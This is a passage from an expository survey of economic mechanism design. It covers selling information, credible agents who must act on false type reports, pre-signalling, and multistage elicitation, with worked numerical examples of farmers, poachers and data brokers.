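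Babaioff and colleagues point out that this method works in general but has practical drawbacks. Every buyer must be able to put down the largest sum he might owe, even if he will probably get most of it back. Setting up a payment, for example by entering credit card details, also takes effort, which may put off buyers who would end up paying nothing.

Chen, Xu and Zheng (2019), in *Selling Information Through Consulting*, consider the huge deposits needed when correlation is weak impractical, so they assume that the buyer and the seller each have a limited budget. They show that the seller can still reach her best revenue by acting as a consultant, who asks the client for his type and recommends an action. Only the method of payment varies:

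| What the seller faces | Best method of payment |
|---|---|
| Type and state independent, buyer's budget known | One payment in advance |
| Type and state independent, buyer's budget private | A deposit of his whole budget, part of which she returns before making her recommendation |
| Type and state correlated | A deposit of his whole budget, which she either keeps or returns together with her own whole budget |

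When the budget is private, the deposit has a different purpose. It serves as evidence of the buyer's budget, since only the buyer with the larger budget can pay it. Suppose one type of buyer values the contents of the locked box at 120 and has 50 to spend, and the other values them at 80 and has 100 to spend. Each type and each key is equally likely, so the answer is worth 60 to the first buyer and 40 to the second. With a single payment, the seller's best price is 40, which both buyers pay. She earns more if she offers the answer either for 50 or for a payment of 100 followed by a refund of 61. The first buyer would prefer the second offer, which costs only 39 after the refund, but he can't put down 100. He therefore pays 50, the second buyer pays a net 39, and the seller earns 44.5 on average.

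When the type and the state are correlated, two possible net payments are enough. In the earlier contract for the locked box, the buyer pays 3.6 if key 0 is right and receives 0.4 if key 1 is right. Suppose the buyer has 5 and the seller has 1. The buyer deposits 5, and the seller names the right key. She keeps the deposit with probability 23/30 if it is key 0 and 1/10 if it is key 1. Otherwise, she returns it with an extra 1. Her average net receipts are still 3.6 for key 0 and −0.4 for key 1.

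Chen and colleagues prove this result by linear-programming duality, but it can also be proved directly. A risk-neutral buyer is indifferent between a fixed payment and a lottery with the same average, so the seller can use just two payment amounts. The seller can then merge all messages that lead to the same recommendation and the same payment, by the averaging argument used earlier for recommendations. This leaves so few messages that a single linear program of polynomial size gives the best mechanism, whereas the method in the 2012 paper relies on exponentially large linear programs.

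A seller may also care what the buyer does with the information. *Selling Information while Being an Interested Party* (2023) lets the seller promise the buyer a payment that depends on his action. The payment can only be a reward, because a buyer who owed a fine would leave without paying it.

### The open problem from 2012

Babaioff and colleagues left open how to find the best protocol for an uncommitted buyer when the seller cannot pay him. They didn't know whether any algorithm could even decide if a given revenue is attainable. For a committed buyer, they could limit the search to one-round mechanisms with a bounded number of messages. When one round may not be enough, there is no obvious limit to how many steps might be useful.

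The general problem still appears to be open. *Sequential Information Selling*, by Förster and Närmann, comes close to it. In their model, a seller offers one priced experiment after another to a buyer who has a private binary signal about a binary state. Their result concerns types who favour different actions and would pay similar amounts for a test that reveals the state. It doesn't cover the surveyor's customers, because both would keep the house without further information.

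Other work assumes the one-round restriction. *The Design and Price of Information*, by Bergemann, Smolin and Bonatti, studies menus of experiments for a buyer with private initial information, and proves that every revenue-maximising menu includes a fully informative experiment. According to Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (2025), the earlier paper also contains an example with three types in which a two-step mechanism separates the types better than a one-step mechanism.

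Rivera Mora and Rodriguez study a buyer with no private information and a seller who cannot commit to her later offers. If the two share the same beliefs about the state, selling in several steps earns her nothing extra. If they openly disagree, she expects to earn more by selling in steps. Suppose a manager is 90% sure he knows whether his firewall needs an update, while the seller thinks both answers are equally likely. A correct decision is worth 1 to him and a wrong one 0, so he will pay at most 0.1 for the answer.

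The seller does better by giving the buyer a free test first. If he is right, the test confirms it with probability 8/9. In all other cases, it leaves him thinking that both answers are equally likely, and he will then pay 0.5 for the full answer. He expects to pay only a fifth of the time, so his expected payment is 0.1. She expects him to pay with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 5/9, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28. The surveyor's free check exploits a similar difference in expectations, but there the two types of owner disagree about how often she will ask for money.

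That difference disappears if buyers have to purchase before they look at their own data. Skënderaj (2025), in *Selling Supplemental Information*, describes a concert promoter who can charge students, who are 30% of the market, up to 50 for a ticket and professionals up to 100. Without data, the promoter charges everyone 100 and earns 70 per customer. Knowing who lives in a house and who lives in a flat would raise this to 73.4, and knowing each customer's group would raise it to 85. A data broker doesn't know whether the promoter already has the housing data.

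The broker offers complete data for 15 and data on marital status for 11.6. In this market, the only married customers are students in houses and professionals in flats, so marital status identifies each customer's group when combined with the housing data but is worth nothing without it. A promoter with no data pays 15, and one with the housing data pays 11.6. The broker captures the entire value in one round, even without correlated beliefs to exploit. Skënderaj proves that this is always possible if the buyer has only two actions, but not always if the buyer has more.

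## Agents bound by their reports: untruthful mechanisms and early signals, 2010 to 2024

A buyer who lies to a data seller about his type can still use the data however he likes. In other settings, an agent who lies has to go on behaving as if his report were true, so the report limits what he can do next as well as giving the principal information.

### False claims that the agent has to keep up

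Bidders who meet in the same auction every week can learn one another's values from their bids, so many studies of repeated auctions assume that everyone eventually knows everyone else's values. Kash and Parkes (2010), in *Impersonation Strategies in Auctions*, pointed out that a bidder can prevent this by bidding from the start as if they had a different value.

In one example, a network owner divides bandwidth between two users in proportion to their bids, and each user pays what he bid. The whole bandwidth is worth 2 to the first user and 1 to the second. If both know this, they bid 4/9 and 2/9. The first user gets two thirds of the bandwidth and gains 2 × 2/3 − 4/9 = 8/9. If he instead imitates a user with a value of 3, the bids settle at 9/16 and 3/16, and his gain rises to 2 × 3/4 − 9/16 = 15/16.

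He has to keep bidding like a user with a value of 3. Against a bid of 3/16, he would gain the most, 0.96, by bidding about 0.42, but a user with a value of 3 wouldn't bid that, so his rival would realize he was pretending. Kash and Parkes ignore what the bidders earn while they are still learning. They prove that if bidding settles in a way that gives nobody a reason to impersonate another type, it produces the same outcomes as some mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

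*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studied the same behaviour in games where a principal commits to a strategy and an agent responds to it. In the main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher's type, A or B, depends on the current prices of wildlife products, and the two types are equally likely.

| Patrol and attack | Ranger | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
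|---|---|---|---|
| She patrols area 1, he attacks area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| She patrols area 1, he attacks area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| She patrols area 2, he attacks area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| She patrols area 2, he attacks area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a poacher known to be type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. He then expects 0 from attacking either area, and she earns 1/2 if he attacks area 1. Against a known type B, she should divide her time equally between the areas, which earns her 0. But if she infers his type from his behaviour, a type-A poacher will behave like type B until she settles on the equal split. He can then attack area 1 and expect 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1.

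The ranger can stop this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher behaves like type B. A genuine type-B poacher then attacks area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff against him only from 0 to about −0.005. A type-A poacher who imitates type B must also attack area 2, where he expects 1/2 × 1/3 − 1/2 × 1 = −1/3. He therefore prefers to behave as type A, and the ranger earns nearly 1/4 on average. If she used the same patrols against both types, she could earn no more than 0.

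Imitation can also benefit the principal. Suppose that she and the agent each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. She commits first and can't randomise. The agent never wants to cooperate, so she doesn't either, and both lose 2. But if he pretends to be someone who would cooperate when she does, and has to keep up the pretence, she can safely commit to cooperating, and both lose only 1.

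*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines which false payoffs an agent should show a principal who is trying to learn the agent's real ones.

### The credible agent

In 2024, Gan, Ghosh and Teh applied this kind of imitation to persuasion. Their credible agent can report any type without penalty. After reporting type t′, he takes the action that would be best for type t′ given the signals he has received, even if his true type is t and he would prefer another action.

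A credible agent can't lie and then disobey, so the principal can pay less to keep him honest. The client in the earlier example had to pay her builder 4 even for an easy job, to stop him from reporting a hard one and leaving after a week. A credible builder who reports a hard job has to work for all four weeks, so she can pay him 1 for an easy job and 4 for a hard one.

In the notation used earlier for persuasion, the best truthful mechanism for a credible agent has to satisfy two separate sets of constraints. The first rules out lying and the second rules out disobedience:

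Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) π(a | θ, t) V(θ, a, t) ≥ Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) π(a | θ, t′) V(θ, a, t) for all t and t′,

Σ_θ p(θ) π(a | θ, t) V(θ, a, t) ≥ Σ_θ p(θ) π(a | θ, t) V(θ, b, t) for all t, a and b.

With ten types and ten actions, the program has only 1,100 inequalities, so a computer can solve it quickly. Every truthful mechanism that works for a non-credible agent also satisfies these constraints, so credibility never hurts the principal. But the program finds only the best truthful mechanism, and the principal may do far better with one in which the credible agent lies.

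### A forecast for organic farmers only

Suppose an adviser knows whether the coming season will be wet or dry, which are equally likely. She wants as many farmers as possible to grow organic crops, and she earns 1 for each one who does. One farmer in ten is organic by type, and the rest are conventional. A conventional farmer has these payoffs:

| Conventional farmer's crop | Wet season | Dry season |
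|---|---|---|
| Conventional, suited to wet | 4 | 1 |
| Conventional, suited to dry | 1 | 4 |
| Organic, suited to wet | 3 | 0 |
| Organic, suited to dry | 0 | 3 |

In a version of an example by Gan, Ghosh and Teh, an organic farmer gets 1 from an organic crop that suits the season, gets 0 from one that doesn't, and loses 1 on any conventional crop. Whatever the season, a conventional farmer does better with a conventional crop than with the organic crop suited to the same weather.

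In a truthful mechanism, conventional farmers say they are conventional and then grow conventional crops. The adviser therefore earns only 0.1 per farmer, whatever she tells them.

The adviser can instead ask each farmer to register as organic or conventional, and give the forecast only to those who register as organic. A conventional farmer who registers honestly has to guess the season, so he expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If he registers as organic, he hears the forecast, grows the organic crop that suits the season and gets 3. Every farmer therefore registers as organic, and she earns 1 per farmer.

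She earns ten times as much as with the best truthful mechanism. If only one farmer in a thousand were the organic type, she would earn a thousand times as much, so requiring truthful reports can reduce her earnings by an arbitrarily large factor. The truthful-report property fails here, but the one-round property holds, since each farmer makes one report and she responds once.

A non-credible farmer would register as organic, listen to the forecast and then grow a conventional crop, earning 4. The adviser would again earn 0.1. She profits from the false registrations only because the farmers have to act on them.

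### Why a farmer might keep his word

Gan, Ghosh and Teh offer three reasons why an agent might act on a false report: a contract requires it, he has a reputation to protect, or he dislikes being inconsistent. Any such reason must be strong enough to stop a conventional farmer who has heard the forecast from switching crops to gain 4 − 3 = 1.

A contract can do this if a court can check what he has planted. But then the adviser doesn't need to ask about his type. She could offer the forecast to anyone who signs an agreement to grow an organic crop, or write agreements that match no type's preferences. The credible agent is a better model of schemes with fixed categories, such as an official organic register whose rules the adviser can't change.

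Reputation works only if the farmer is patient. Suppose he faces the same choice every year, and the adviser never again gives a forecast to anyone who has broken his word. He would gain 1 now by switching crops and lose 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 in every later year. If he values each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's, he keeps his word when

0.5 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1,

which means that d must be at least 2/3. A farmer who is about to retire will switch. Kash and Parkes avoid this problem by assuming that only long-run payoffs matter.

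The third reason is the hardest to defend. The farmer must dislike breaking his word enough to give up a gain of 1, but he must not mind making a false claim. If lying bothered him by more than 0.5, he would register honestly and the scheme would fail. In Eilat and Neeman's *Communication with Endogenous Deception Costs* (2021), deception is costly, and the cost rises with the distance between the beliefs a message creates and the beliefs it should have created. People who hate inconsistency may well hate lying too.

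### Working out who should lie

There were only two types of farmer, so it was easy to see whom the farmers should imitate. When there are many types, the principal has to choose a signalling scheme for each possible report and predict which report each type will make. Gan, Ghosh and Teh prove that finding even a roughly optimal mechanism of this kind is NP-hard.

Their proof uses the maximum independent set problem. Given a group of n people in which some pairs are enemies, the task is to find the largest subgroup in which no two people are enemies. This problem is NP-hard to solve even approximately.

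In the persuasion version of the problem, each person is one possible type of agent, and all are equally likely. One further type, the joiner, never occurs, but any agent can imitate it. The principal earns 1 if the agent acts as a joiner would and 0 otherwise. An honest agent who gets no information expects 1/n. If he claims to be a joiner, the principal draws a name from a list and recommends an action associated with that name. Each name has two actions, one for each of two hidden states, so the recommendation also reveals the state. The agent gets 1 if the name is his own, 0 if it belongs to someone he can tolerate, and −n if it belongs to an enemy.

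Suppose there are three people, A, B and C, and B is an enemy of both A and C. If the list contains A and C, each of them expects 1/2 from claiming to be a joiner, which is better than 1/3. B would expect −3 from the same claim, so he stays honest. The principal therefore earns 2/3.

She can't also persuade B. He would claim to be a joiner only if his own name came up at least a third of the time. A would then lose at least 1/3 × 3 = 1 and could gain at most 2/3 from the other names. In general, two enemies never both join, so her best payoff is the size of the largest group without enemies, divided by n. Any method of finding a good mechanism would also give a good estimate of that size.

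So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee her a fraction 1/n^(1−ε) of her best payoff, for any constant ε > 0. This is true even with only two hidden states. With a thousand types, a guarantee of 1/n would give her only a thousandth of her best payoff, and she can't count on doing much better.

The proof adapts one that Gan and colleagues gave in 2019 for games like the ranger's. In those games, the principal can guarantee herself a fraction 1/n by choosing the policy that earns her the most from a single type. If she must choose a single patrol pattern and target for each reported type, finding a good truthful policy is as hard as finding a good policy of any kind. If she can choose at random among several patterns and targets after each report, the best truthful policy becomes easy to compute, but the best policy overall is still hard even to approximate. So in both models,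 the truthful mechanisms that a computer can find quickly may be much worse than mechanisms that it cannot find quickly.

### Announcing the blight first

The farmers' example needed only one question and one response. Now suppose that a season is equally likely to be wet, dry or blighted, and that half the farmers are organic by type. In a blighted season, a conventional farmer loses 4 on any conventional crop and 12 on any organic one. An organic farmer gets 0 from an organic crop in that season and still loses 1 on a conventional one. The other payoffs are unchanged.

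This is a version of a second example by Gan, Ghosh and Teh, and it gives the conventional farmer the same average payoffs as theirs. If he registers as organic before he hears anything, he has to grow an organic crop in every season. Even if the adviser then tells him exactly what the weather will be, he expects

(3 + 3 − 12)/3 = −2.

If he registers honestly and grows the wet-season conventional crop without any information, he expects

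(4 + 1 − 4)/3 = 1/3.

So he always registers honestly, whatever the adviser promises to tell him afterwards. Only the organic farmers grow organic crops, and she earns 1/2 per farmer.

The adviser could also announce whether there will be blight before anyone registers. Sending a signal about the hidden state before asking for the agent's type is called pre-signalling. If she announces no blight, she again offers to tell registered organic farmers whether the season will be wet or dry. A conventional farmer expects a payoff of 2.5 if he registers honestly and 3 if he registers as organic, so all farmers register as organic and grow organic crops. There is no blight in two seasons out of three, so the adviser earns at least 2/3.

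Gan, Ghosh and Teh stop at this figure because it already exceeds 1/2, but the adviser also earns something in blighted seasons. After a warning of blight, conventional farmers register honestly and grow conventional crops, while organic farmers still grow organic ones. Half the farmers are organic and a third of seasons are blighted, which adds 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and brings her total to 5/6.

She can raise it a little further by making the announcement less precise. Suppose she gives the all-clear in every wet or dry season and also in one blighted season out of eight. After an all-clear, the probability of blight is then

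(1/3 × 1/8) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/8) = 1/17.

A conventional farmer now expects 36/17, or about 2.12, whether he registers honestly or as organic, so he is just willing to register as organic. The adviser earns 1 after an all-clear, which she gives with probability 17/24, and 1/2 after a warning. Her average is 41/48, or about 0.854, compared with 0.833 from the precise announcement. If she gave the all-clear in more blighted seasons, conventional farmers would register honestly. No other single announcement before registration gives her a higher average.

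Adding an early signal doesn't make the general problem easier to solve. In the example with the joiner, the principal gains nothing from the signal, so finding a good mechanism is just as hard with it as without it.

### Why the adviser cannot simulate the registration

The adviser's precise announcement leads a conventional farmer to register as organic in two seasons out of three and as conventional in the third. To apply the simulation argument, the adviser would ask him his true type before announcing anything, then register him the way he would have chosen.

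If he truthfully reports "conventional", she can treat him as she would a registered organic farmer when there is no blight and give him the forecast. But his report commits him to acting like a conventional farmer, so he uses the forecast to grow a conventional crop. She can give him the information he would have received by falsely registering as organic, but she cannot impose the obligation that came with that registration.

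Asking him to say "organic" at the start doesn't work either, because a report made before any signal would bind him in every season, including blighted ones. The early announcement lets him take on the obligation in some seasons and avoid it in others.

He would like to report "organic unless there is blight", but neither type behaves that way. Suppose the register had a third category for cautious farmers, who grow organic crops in wet and dry seasons and conventional ones in blighted seasons. The adviser could then ask first and promise a full forecast to anyone who registered as cautious. A conventional farmer would expect (3 + 3 − 4)/3 = 2/3 from registering as cautious, more than the 1/3 he gets from reporting honestly. The adviser would again earn 5/6, without an early announcement. A contract that named the permitted crops for each kind of season would have the same effect. The advantage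 of pre-signalling therefore depends on the list of types that an agent can claim to be, and it is greatest when that list is short and fixed.

The false registrations are also essential. The averaging argument against early signals applies when reports are free, and it also applies to a credible agent if he is honest after every signal. Pre-signalling therefore helps the adviser only because the conventional farmer lies after one announcement and tells the truth after the other.

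### What changes if there is no hidden state

The ranger has no private information about a hidden state. She could still make a random announcement before she learned the poacher's type, for example by tossing a coin and choosing one policy after heads and another after tails. But this can't increase her best payoff. If announcement s has probability p(s) and leads to a policy that earns her u(s), her average is

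Σ_s p(s) u(s),

which is never more than the largest u(s). She could drop the announcement and always use the policy that earns the most. Since announcing something first can't help, she loses nothing by asking first and acting afterwards, though the answers she gets may be false, as in the example where the agent pretended to be someone who returns favours.

The adviser can't use the same shortcut. She would like to begin every season with an all-clear, but her announcement affects what the farmers do only if it gives them information about the weather. If she gave the all-clear in every season, they would still put the probability of blight at 1/3, and conventional farmers would register honestly.

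The ranger may gain by choosing at random among several outcomes after the poacher has shown a type, because the poacher must decide which type to imitate before he knows the result. She may also gain by offering a choice of outcomes to everyone who imitates the same type, since two poachers who tell the same lie may prefer different outcomes.

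## Agents bound by their reports: additional questions and the number of rounds, 2024

A farmer who registers as organic tells the adviser something about himself and also takes on an obligation. Sometimes the adviser needs the information without the obligation. Gan, Ghosh and Teh therefore let the principal add a second kind of question, which they call non-binding elicitation. It offers the agent a menu of ways the mechanism could proceed, and his choice doesn't restrict what he does later. For example, the adviser might ask a farmer which of two forecasting services he would like before he registers as anything.

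### Rice farmers and millet farmers

In a version of their example, a season is equally likely to be wet, dry or blighted, and the adviser knows which. Half the farmers are rice farmers by type and half are millet farmers. The adviser earns 1 for every organic crop, whatever the season. A rice farmer has these payoffs:

| Rice farmer's choice | Wet | Dry | Blighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic rice | 1 | −1,000 | −1 |
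| Conventional rice | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Organic millet | −1,000 | 2 | −1,000 |
| Conventional millet | −1,000 | 3 | −1,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A millet farmer's payoffs are the same as a rice farmer's, but with rice and millet swapped and wet and dry swapped. Both types are credible, so a farmer who registers as either type then acts as that type would.

The adviser wants a rice farmer to behave differently in each season. In a wet season, he grows organic rice of his own accord. In a dry season, he would rather grow conventional millet, but a millet farmer would grow organic millet, so she wants him to register as a millet farmer. In a blighted season, neither type plants anything if he knows about the blight. To get an organic crop from a rice farmer in that season, she has to keep him from knowing whether the season is blighted or wet.

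She can do nearly all of this by offering two services. Take 300 seasons, 100 of each kind. Service R works like this:

- In every wet season and 99 of the blighted ones, she announces "not dry" and says nothing more.
- In every dry season and the remaining blighted one, she announces "not wet". She then offers to name the exact season to any farmer who registers as a millet farmer.

Service M is the mirror image. Choosing a service commits a farmer to nothing.

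A rice farmer who has chosen R and hears "not dry" plants organic rice, because over those 199 seasons he gains 100 and loses 99. If he hears "not wet", planting conventional millet would gain him 300 and lose him 1,000 over those 101 seasons. He could leave his field empty and get 0, but he does better to register as a millet farmer and hear the exact season. He then gets 200 by growing organic millet in the 100 dry seasons and leaves his field empty in the blighted one.

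His total is 201 from R but would be only 100 from M. Under M, "not dry" covers the wet seasons and one blighted season, and it comes with an offer to tell registered rice farmers the season. He would accept and grow organic rice in the wet seasons. After "not wet", which covers the dry seasons and 99 blighted ones, he would plant nothing. So he chooses R, and a millet farmer chooses M for the same reasons.

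The adviser gets an organic crop in 299 seasons out of 300. More generally, let δ be the share of blighted seasons that R puts under "not wet". Those are the only seasons without an organic crop, so she earns

1 − δ/3.

Gan, Ghosh and Teh set δ at 10 divided by the large loss, so δ is 0.01 here. δ can't be zero, because a rice farmer who was certain of dry weather would register honestly and grow conventional millet. The one blighted season in 101 gives him a reason to trade his registration for the forecast.

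### What she earns without the menu

Without the menu, she can earn 2/3 with a single honest round. She asks each farmer his type and tells a rice farmer only whether the season is dry. If the season is dry, he grows conventional millet and she earns nothing. Otherwise, he is indifferent between planting organic rice and planting nothing, so he plants the rice. She treats millet farmers symmetrically.

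Adding an early announcement hardly helps. Suppose that after some announcement the season is wet with probability A and dry with probability B. A farmer registered for rice can earn the principal money only by growing organic rice, and he plants it only if a wet season is at least as likely as not. So she gets at most 2A from that registration and, by the same reasoning, at most 2B from the other registration. If both types of farmer register honestly, she gets at most A + B on average.

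Now suppose that some millet farmers register as rice farmers. Planting organic rice gains a millet farmer 2 in a wet season and costs him 1,000 in any other. He can always get 0 by registering honestly, so he will accept at most one planting in the wrong season for every 500 in the right one. She therefore earns at most 1.002A from anyone who registers as a rice farmer, including genuine rice farmers, because everyone who makes the same registration gets the same advice. So in every case she earns at most 1.002(A + B). Since A + B averages 2/3, no mechanism of this kind earns her more than 0.668.

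Gan, Ghosh and Teh prove only that she earns no more than 1 − δ, or 0.99 with these numbers. That bound is enough for their purpose, but it makes the benefit of the menu look small, when the menu raises her payoff by about half. Their proof also assigns probability 1/4 to the blighted state and 1/3 to the first type, while the example uses 1/3 and 1/2, so the proof's intermediate constants don't apply to the example as they state it.

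The menu matters because the two types need different announcements. To get rice from a rice farmer in a blighted season, she has to make the same announcement as in wet seasons, whereas with a millet farmer she has to make the same announcement as in dry ones. She must therefore know the farmer's type before she chooses an announcement. A binding question would reveal his type, but it would also fix his registration too early.

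### Four stages are enough

Gan, Ghosh and Teh prove that the principal gains nothing from using more than four stages, as long as every binding question asks for the agent's exact type. The four stages are a non-binding question, a signal, a binding question and a second signal. For any mechanism that uses signals, non-binding questions and binding questions in any number and order, some four-stage mechanism earns the principal at least as much.

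The proof starts by tidying up the binding questions. An agent who has reported a type has to give the same answer if she asks again, so one binding question on each path is enough. If a path has none, she can ask at the very end, when an honest answer changes nothing. The proof then rebuilds the mechanism in four steps:

1. Make one copy of the whole mechanism for each type, and begin by asking the agent which copy he wants. The copies are identical, so each type is content to choose the one that bears his name.
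2. Remove the later non-binding questions. In the copy for rice farmers, the principal knows how a rice farmer would answer each of them, so she goes straight to what would have followed. Rice farmers lose nothing. Millet farmers now have fewer options in that copy, so they have no new reason to choose it.
3. Combine any signals that follow one another directly into a single signal. Only the four stages remain.
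4. Merge all the early signals that lead the agent to report the same type, and then all the later signals that lead him to take the same action. Each signal becomes a recommendation, such as "register as a millet farmer" or "grow organic millet".

The second step is the simulation argument, and the fourth is the averaging argument from Myerson's 1982 model.

In this form, a rice farmer first asks for service R. The adviser tells him to register as a rice farmer in wet seasons and in 99% of blighted ones, and as a millet farmer otherwise. After he registers, she tells him what to plant.

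### Honest first, obedient second

The theorem is an unusual revelation principle because only the agent's first answer has to be truthful, with each type picking the option meant for him. In his second answer, the agent obeys the principal and reports whichever type she recommends, even if it isn't his own.

The proof can't remove the binding question, because the principal can send the agent's messages for him but can't take on his obligations. Registering can be treated as an action, much as Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz treat the presentation of evidence. The mechanism then looks like one of Myerson's multistage mechanisms, with a report followed by two recommended actions, except in how the agent chooses the last action. A rice farmer who has registered as a millet farmer picks his crop by a millet farmer's payoffs, so the adviser's advice about crops has to suit his registered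 type rather than his true one.

The truthful-report property therefore holds for the free question but not for the binding one. The one-round property also fails, although two rounds are always enough.

In the theorem, the first question has one option for each type, so an agent who picks an option in effect reports a type. Gan, Ghosh and Teh still count the answer as non-binding because the question is about how to proceed and doesn't mention types. That seems right if a contract holds the farmer to his entry on the register, where his choice of service never appears. It is less convincing if he keeps his word because he hates being inconsistent, since a farmer who has just asked for the rice farmers' service might not like to register as a millet farmer a minute later.

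### The linear program

The theorem fixes the shape of the mechanism, so the principal only has to choose probabilities. As before, f(i) is the probability of type i, p(θ) is the probability of state θ, U is her payoff and V is the agent's. She chooses two sets of numbers:

- x_i(j | θ) is the probability that, in state θ, she tells an agent who chose option i to report type j.
- y_ijk(a | θ) is the probability that she does so and that, if he then reports type k, she recommends action a.

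The second set includes reports that she didn't recommend (k different from j), because she has to decide what would follow them. Her problem is to

maximise Σ_i f(i) Σ_{θ,j,a} p(θ) y_ijj(a | θ) U(θ, a).

The probabilities x_i(j | θ) have to add up to 1 over j, and the two sets have to fit together:

Σ_a y_ijk(a | θ) = x_i(j | θ) for all i, j, k and θ.

Her recommended action has to be best for the type that the agent has reported:

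Σ_θ p(θ) y_ijk(a | θ) V(θ, a, k) ≥ Σ_θ p(θ) y_ijk(a | θ) V(θ, b, k) for all i, j, k, a and b.

For the remaining constraints, write R_i(ℓ, j, k) for what an agent whose true type is i gets if he chooses option ℓ, hears "report j" and reports k, weighted by the probability that he hears it:

R_i(ℓ, j, k) = Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) y_ℓjk(a | θ) V(θ, a, i).

He has to be willing to report the type she recommends,

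R_i(i, j, j) ≥ R_i(i, j, k) for all i, j and k,

and to choose his own option at the start, even though he could choose another and then report whatever suits him:

Σ_j R_i(i, j, j) ≥ Σ_j max_k R_i(ℓ, j, k) for all i and ℓ.

The maximum in the last line isn't linear, but adding one variable for each combination of i, ℓ and j removes it, as it did earlier for the non-credible agent. The other constraints are linear because the y's already contain the product of two probabilities. With ten types, ten actions and two states, there are about 21,000 variables and just under 100,000 inequalities, not counting those that keep probabilities from being negative. The best truthful mechanism needs 1,100 inequalities, far fewer, but the number here still grows only polynomially, so a computer can find the best four-stage mechanism in polynomial time.

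### Why the larger problem is easier

Finding even a roughly optimal mechanism with two or three stages is NP-hard, but adding another stage makes the problem easier. The joiner example shows why. Everyone who claimed to be a joiner faced the same list of names, so the principal had to find the largest group without enemies, which was the hard part.

With a menu, she can first ask each person his name without binding him to the answer, then give him a separate list containing only the name he gives. Someone who then claims to be a joiner gets 1 for certain, compared with the 1/n he expects from an honest report without information. Nobody gains by giving a false name, because his list would then contain either someone he tolerates, worth 0 to him, or an enemy, worth −n. So everybody joins and she earns 1. If a thousand people were all one another's enemies, she would have earned 1/1,000 without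 the menu.

In the two-stage problem, the principal must decide which types will make which false report, and each decision changes what she can offer the other types who make the same report. These are yes-or-no choices, and the possible combinations multiply. With the menu, each type has his own scheme, and the principal can smoothly adjust the probability, x_i(j | θ), that he lies. An early signal can't give each type his own scheme, because every type hears the same signal.

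### Asking for only part of the answer

So far, every binding question has asked for the agent's exact type. In partial information elicitation, the principal asks which group of types the agent belongs to, and his answer is binding. He may still lie, but his later answers and actions must fit the group he named. The principal can reveal some information and then ask him to narrow the group down.

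This can add a great deal when the agent is credible, but it adds nothing when his reports don't bind him. Suppose that a season is either wet or dry, with equal probability. Every farmer is conventional by type but can register in any of three categories: conventional, organic rice or organic millet. A farmer who registers in one of the organic categories always grows that organic crop. Rice suits a wet season and millet a dry one. A conventional farmer gets 1 from a conventional crop that suits the season, 0 from an organic crop that suits it, and −2 from any crop that doesn't. The adviser earns 1 only for an organic crop that suits the season.

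| What the adviser does | What the farmer does | She earns |
|---|---|---|
| Names the season, then asks for his category | Registers as conventional, grows the right conventional crop | 0 |
| Asks for his category, then names the season to organic farmers | Registers as conventional, guesses the season | 0 |
| Asks "conventional or organic?", names the season to organic farmers, then asks "rice or millet?" | Says "organic", registers for the right crop and grows it | 1 |

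In the last row, a farmer who says "conventional" gets no forecast and expects (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. If he says "organic", he can no longer grow conventional crops, but he learns the season and can pick the category that suits it, which gives him 0.

Without the partial question, the principal earns nothing, however many signals and menus she adds. When a farmer registers for organic rice, he has some belief about the weather. Whatever it is, he could instead register as conventional and grow conventional rice. That is better for him by 1 in a wet season, and in a dry season he loses 2 either way. If he is certain that the season is dry, he can grow conventional millet instead. The same argument applies to organic millet. Gan, Ghosh and Teh prove only that, in their version, the principal earns less than 1 unless she uses partial questions.

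The adviser would not need the partial question if the register had a category for organic farmers who grow whatever suits the season. A farmer who says "organic" before he hears the forecast, and "rice" or "millet" afterwards, in effect places himself in that missing category.

### A chain of denials

There is no fixed number of partial questions that is always enough. To show this, Gan, Ghosh and Teh use an example with n states, which we can describe with three kinds of weather. Each has a conventional crop and an organic crop that suit it. The register has four categories, and a farmer who knows the weather grows what his category prefers:

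| Category | Weather 1 | Weather 2 | Weather 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional |
| 1 | Organic | Conventional | Conventional |
| 2 | Nothing | Organic | Conventional |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Organic |

Every farmer's true category is 0, and the three kinds of weather are equally likely. A farmer gets 1 from a conventional crop that suits the weather and 0 from an unsuitable one or an empty field. An organic crop that suits the weather gives him 0 in weathers 1 and 2 but 1 in weather 3, and an unsuitable one ruins him. The adviser again earns 1 for an organic crop that suits the weather.

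She first asks, "Are you in category 0?" If he says no, she tells him whether the weather is 1. If it is, he can no longer grow conventional crop 1, which only category 0 grows, so he may as well register in category 1 and grow the organic crop. If the weather isn't 1, she asks, "Are you in category 1?" If he says no again, she tells him whether the weather is 2, and so on. Once he says yes, she tells him nothing more.

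The farmer is willing to keep denying. If he admits at the start to being in category 0, he has to guess among three conventional crops and expects 1/3. If he denies everything to the end, he gets 1 in weather 3 and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1/3. Once he learns that the weather isn't 1, admitting and denying each give him 1/2 on average. He is indifferent each time, so by the usual convention he does what the adviser prefers, and she earns 1 in every season. Gan, Ghosh and Teh note that a small bonus for the earlier organic crops would make him strictly prefer to keep denying.

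She can't shorten the chain, because each denial has to come after one piece of news and before the next. If she names the exact weather as soon as he has denied category 0, and it is weather 2, he registers in category 1 and grows the conventional crop, which gives him 1. So he has to deny category 1 before he learns that the weather is 2. But he can't deny category 1 until she has ruled out weather 1, because only a farmer in that category grows organic crop 1.

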